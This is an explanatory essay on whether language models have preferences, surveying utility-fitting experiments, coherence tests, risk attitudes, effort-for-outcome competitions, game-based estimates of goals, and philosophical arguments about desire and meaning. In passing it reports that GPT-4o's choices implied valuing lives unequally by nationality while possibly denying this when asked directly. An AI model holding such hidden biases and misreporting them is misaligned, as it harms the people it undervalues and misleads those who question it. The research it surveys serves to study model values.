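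P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse has 0, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the kayak 84 percent of the time.

Finally, the researchers test the fitted utilities on pairs they left out of the fit. A function merely copied from the answers, like the policy-matching utility, couldn't predict the answers for these pairs. The fitted utilities must predict the answers for any of the 124,750 pairs using two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 in all. If they predict the held-out answers well, the answers contain a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

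### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 models with downloadable weights and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's best models. Models that were more capable, as measured by their score on a broad multiple-choice exam, gave more decisive answers and had fewer circular preferences, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

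More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

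A model could do all this without wanting anything. A well-read person guessing how most people would rank the 500 outcomes could also answer consistently, since an asteroid impact is obviously worse than a kayak. More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text.

But some of the fitted values don't look like guesses about popular opinion. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if someone asks directly. The researchers calculated this rate by fitting the utility of saving N people from a country as a × ln(N) + b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them depends on the difference in b divided by a. The rate is ten to one if a is 1 and the difference in b is 2.3, but also if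 a is 0.1 and the difference is 0.23. A slight preference for one country can therefore produce a dramatic exchange rate if the model's choices depend little on how many people are saved.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations while it read about that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted ones. Since the model had nothing to compare the outcome with, its activations couldn't just be recording the result of a comparison, as Hayden and Niv suspected of some neurons. But the activations could still be recording how good people generally consider such an outcome. They also might not affect the model's choices, just as the critic in the CoinRun agent tracked something like value without controlling the agent's moves. A stronger test would be to change the activations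 and see whether the choices change too, as Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban.

When two outcomes were close, models often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie, and counting these answers as 50–50 improved their predictions. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way, and slightly improving one option would test for that.

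### Slightly better options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed options in this way to test whether models' preferences are coherent. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made each the middle rung of a ladder, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. If the original outcome were the end of a famine, a higher rung might have the famine end sooner. One AI model wrote the rungs, people revised some of them, and a second AI model checked that it could put each ladder's rungs in the intended order.

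The models being tested then chose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers an outcome to a fixed statement should also prefer a better version of that outcome, so it should never become less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as the rungs get better. On average across 16 models and settings, 59.5 percent of the comparisons between a ladder and a fixed statement met this condition. But when the models chose between two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time.

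Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows how often six of them met the condition with reasoning turned off and with it turned on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

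Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5, and GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. Size mattered less than reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 percent without it. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that smaller models may become more consistent when developers train them to imitate larger ones, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

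The condition is strict because one dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a score of 59.5 percent would mean a dip at only about one step in twelve. But the condition is also lenient, because a model whose choices were the same at every rung would always pass. This may partly explain why Opus 4.6 had the highest score, since its choices changed little between the bottom rung and the top.

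Models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains much more disagreement about the first two topics than about saving lives and species.

This evidence narrows the earlier claim of coherence. A utility function can predict most choices among 500 very different outcomes even if the model handles small differences badly. The models did respond to the improvements, since knowing the rung helped predict held-out choices. People might not score close to 100 percent on such a test either, given how easily psychologists have led them to contradict themselves about bets.

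### Attitudes to risk and the letter A

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by writing a single token. For the seven models with downloadable weights, they could read the score each model gives every token. Software divides each score by a *temperature*, which sets how random the output is, and then turns the results into probabilities with the formula used in Boltzmann rationality. We can therefore always treat the scores as utilities for tokens, even if the prompt is nonsense. Only an experiment can show whether the scores for "A" and "B" depend in a stable way on the portfolios those letters stand for.

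A simple formula largely describes how the models choose between portfolios. Each model's utility for a portfolio is V = m − bR, where m is the expected return in percent, R is the square of m plus the square of the return's standard deviation, and b measures the model's aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6 and a standard deviation of 15, and another has 12 and 35, so that R is 261 for the first and 1,369 for the second. A model with b = 0.003 values them at 5.2 and 7.9 and chooses the riskier one. A model with b = 0.011 values them at 3.1 and −3.1 and chooses the safer one. All twelve models were averse to risk, with values of b in about this range. In the seven models with readable scores, the formula accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the difference between the two scores.

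Every model also preferred portfolios with both a higher return and less risk. Circular preferences were rare in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which was consistent in only 86 percent of the relevant sets of three.

The labels caused more trouble. When A and B stood for identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put an average of at least 95 percent of the probability on one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two should not have affected the choice between them, but it did. For Gemma 4, it typically changed the odds fifteenfold.

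Buchanan and Foster showed the models each pair in both orders and canceled out the effect of position before estimating attitudes to risk. This correction rests on the normative assumption that the models care about the portfolios rather than the letters labeling them. The assumption is sensible, but the orderly preferences appear only after the correction. A model managing someone's savings would usually see the options in one order, and when two portfolios were nearly tied, that order could determine which one it bought.

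The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices matched the target closely. Mazeika and colleagues had trained the same model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, raising its agreement on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A preference could still be real while it lasts, even if training can replace it this easily.

### Working for a preferred outcome

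Someone who wants an outcome will usually make some effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do. They first repeated the standard experiment with seven models. The outcomes were government policies or saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

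Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges, which couldn't see what the sponsor had promised, decided which text was better. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

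| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their essays, even when the gaps in utility were larger or the models could reason before writing. They wrote no better when the outcome was saving 1,000 people than when the competition had no outcome attached. They could have done better, since they did when the prompt urged them to try hard.

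The models' rankings seem to fail Stalnaker's test for desire, but that test depends on what someone believes, so the rankings might pass if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. A person who thought the competition was fictional wouldn't work harder for it either. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, because they did make the writing worse. But mentioning something harmful could worsen a model's writing even if the model believed nothing about the sponsor.

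A model's preferences can also show in what it recommends, even if they have little or no influence on how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks.

### Goals and errors in games

A model could also want an outcome but pursue it badly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate goals from errors by having three models play games with a scripted partner, whose strategy they explained in the prompt.

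In one game, each player gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the player, a net loss of 0.4, and gives the partner 0.7. Someone who weighs both players' earnings equally will contribute everything, and someone who cares only about their own earnings will contribute nothing. In the second game, players can pay to avoid a shared loss, and in the third, they share a resource that can run out. Choices in all three games also affect an imaginary environment.

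The researchers described a model's goals by the weight it gave to money, to equality between the players, and to the environment. A further number, *altruism*, is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. Five more numbers describe how the model makes decisions:

- how reliably it picks the better action
- how much it discounts the future
- how often it looks only one step ahead
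- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it acts at random

These two sets of numbers are a reward function and a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the researchers estimated them together from the model's moves.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide behavior between preferences and planning. A model might contribute little because it is indifferent to its partner or because it fails to think ahead. Their method makes two normative assumptions. It starts by assuming that models plan fairly well, and it rules out planners that systematically aim for the worse action.

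The models also completed 15 sets of simpler choices, most of which economists use to measure people's concern for others or the environment. In these choices, with no instructions about what to value, the models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally. In the games, they showed almost no altruism and gave the environment less weight. The simpler choices did not predict the models' behavior even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness can't fully explain the difference.

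The models only wrote text in both the games and the simpler choices, and the tokens were imaginary, so the games did not necessarily reveal more about what the models wanted. A prompt about a game may lead a model to write as people do when they are playing to win. The estimates were somewhat stable across games, however. When the researchers gave the models explicit priorities, the numbers estimated from one game usually predicted moves in another at least as well as the assumption that a model followed its instructions perfectly.

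Those instructions had large effects. Models told to care only about their own earnings had an average altruism of 0.05 in the games, compared with 0.93 for models told to care only about their partner's earnings.

### Weights, character or conversation

The weights were the same in both cases, which makes it hard to call them selfish or generous. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The weights could still have preferences of their own, just as an actor could play all three politicians and still have political opinions, but we would need a way to detect those preferences behind the parts that the model plays.

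Another possible holder of the utilities from the standard experiment is the assistant, the character that developers train a model to adopt by default. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put the questions after long passages about software. There is also some evidence that assistant training makes a model more coherent. GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1 percent of the ladder comparisons before this training, though Ajayi and colleagues had to measure that version differently. But if the assistant has one set of preferences, we have to explain why it shares equally in simple choices and keeps everything for itself in games.

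The third candidate is a single conversation. A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, including any goal a user set, unless other software gives it a memory. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role, and that it is often better to think of it as many possible characters at once than as one. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it had never settled on one.

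A preference could be unsettled in the same way. If a language model picks the kayak on one run and the horse on the next, the random utility model describes a single agent whose utilities vary. We could equally say that two characters gave the two answers. Ajayi and colleagues cite several studies that found stable internal states corresponding to a model's personas. These findings make a lasting character more plausible, at least for the traits those states control.

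Treating each conversation as a separate bearer of preferences would change what the experiments measure. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, so no bearer would have made more than one choice, and none could have chosen inconsistently. The fitted utility function would then describe a population, like the worms that each faced only one pair of prices.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a larger system, the *language agent*, which combines a language model with files that store the agent's observations, plans and goals. Their main examples are the 25 or so characters that researchers created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

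In such a system the goal is easy to find, because it is a sentence in a file. Changing the sentence would change what the agent does, much as changing one instruction would stop the searching vacuum cleaner from cleaning. If the language model were replaced with another of similar ability, the agent would presumably keep planning the party. The goal therefore seems to belong to the whole system rather than to the weights.

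### What philosophers conclude

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires on most theories, including Stalnaker's and interpretationism. If an agent planning a party talks to many others about it, for example, an observer would find it hard to explain what connects those conversations without attributing the goal of a party to the agent. One theory that may exclude language agents holds that to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. On that theory, machines have no desires if they can't have conscious experiences.

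In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether ordinary language models and chatbots have minds into two parts. The first is whether a model has internal states that represent the world. They take five conditions from different theories: such states should carry information, affect behavior, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. One of their examples is a model that learned Othello only from lists of moves. Probes predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

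Goldstein and Levinstein's second question is whether chatbots have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of desire requires. They find the behavior of models in games suggestive but inconclusive. The results of Abels and colleagues on this question are mixed. The models' priorities were fairly stable from one game to another but differed between games and simpler choices.

In 2024, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald pointed out that a language model can invent a name for something and go on using it, even though no earlier author gave that name its meaning. This doesn't fit the common view of a language model as something like a library, which passes on what its authors meant. They suggest that we could explain the naming if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, and an interpretationist could take that as a reason to attribute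 them. They regard this as limited support, and they stress that very simple creatures could also have such attitudes without being conscious.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar link between meaning and intention. In one example, Sita mistakes a baseball bat in a window for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Her listeners can see what it is and assume she means the baseball bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must help determine what her words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, partly because they learn only from text and have no information about the things that words refer to. Their outputs would therefore mean nothing, even though people can learn from them.

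Many current models also learn from images, which weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons. More importantly, their argument can't settle whether models have desires, because it assumes that models lack the closely related states they call intentions. Lederman and Mahowald infer from the apparent meaning of the text that there may be intentions behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason in the opposite direction, from the absence of intentions to the absence of meaning. We need other evidence to decide between them.

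If a model meant nothing by writing the letter "A", we couldn't treat the letter as a statement of what the model prefers, but it could still be evidence of a preference. A rat doesn't mean anything by pressing a lever, but the devaluation test can show whether it is pressing to get sugar. The writing competition didn't rely on what the models said about their preferences either, because the judges only had to decide which text was better.
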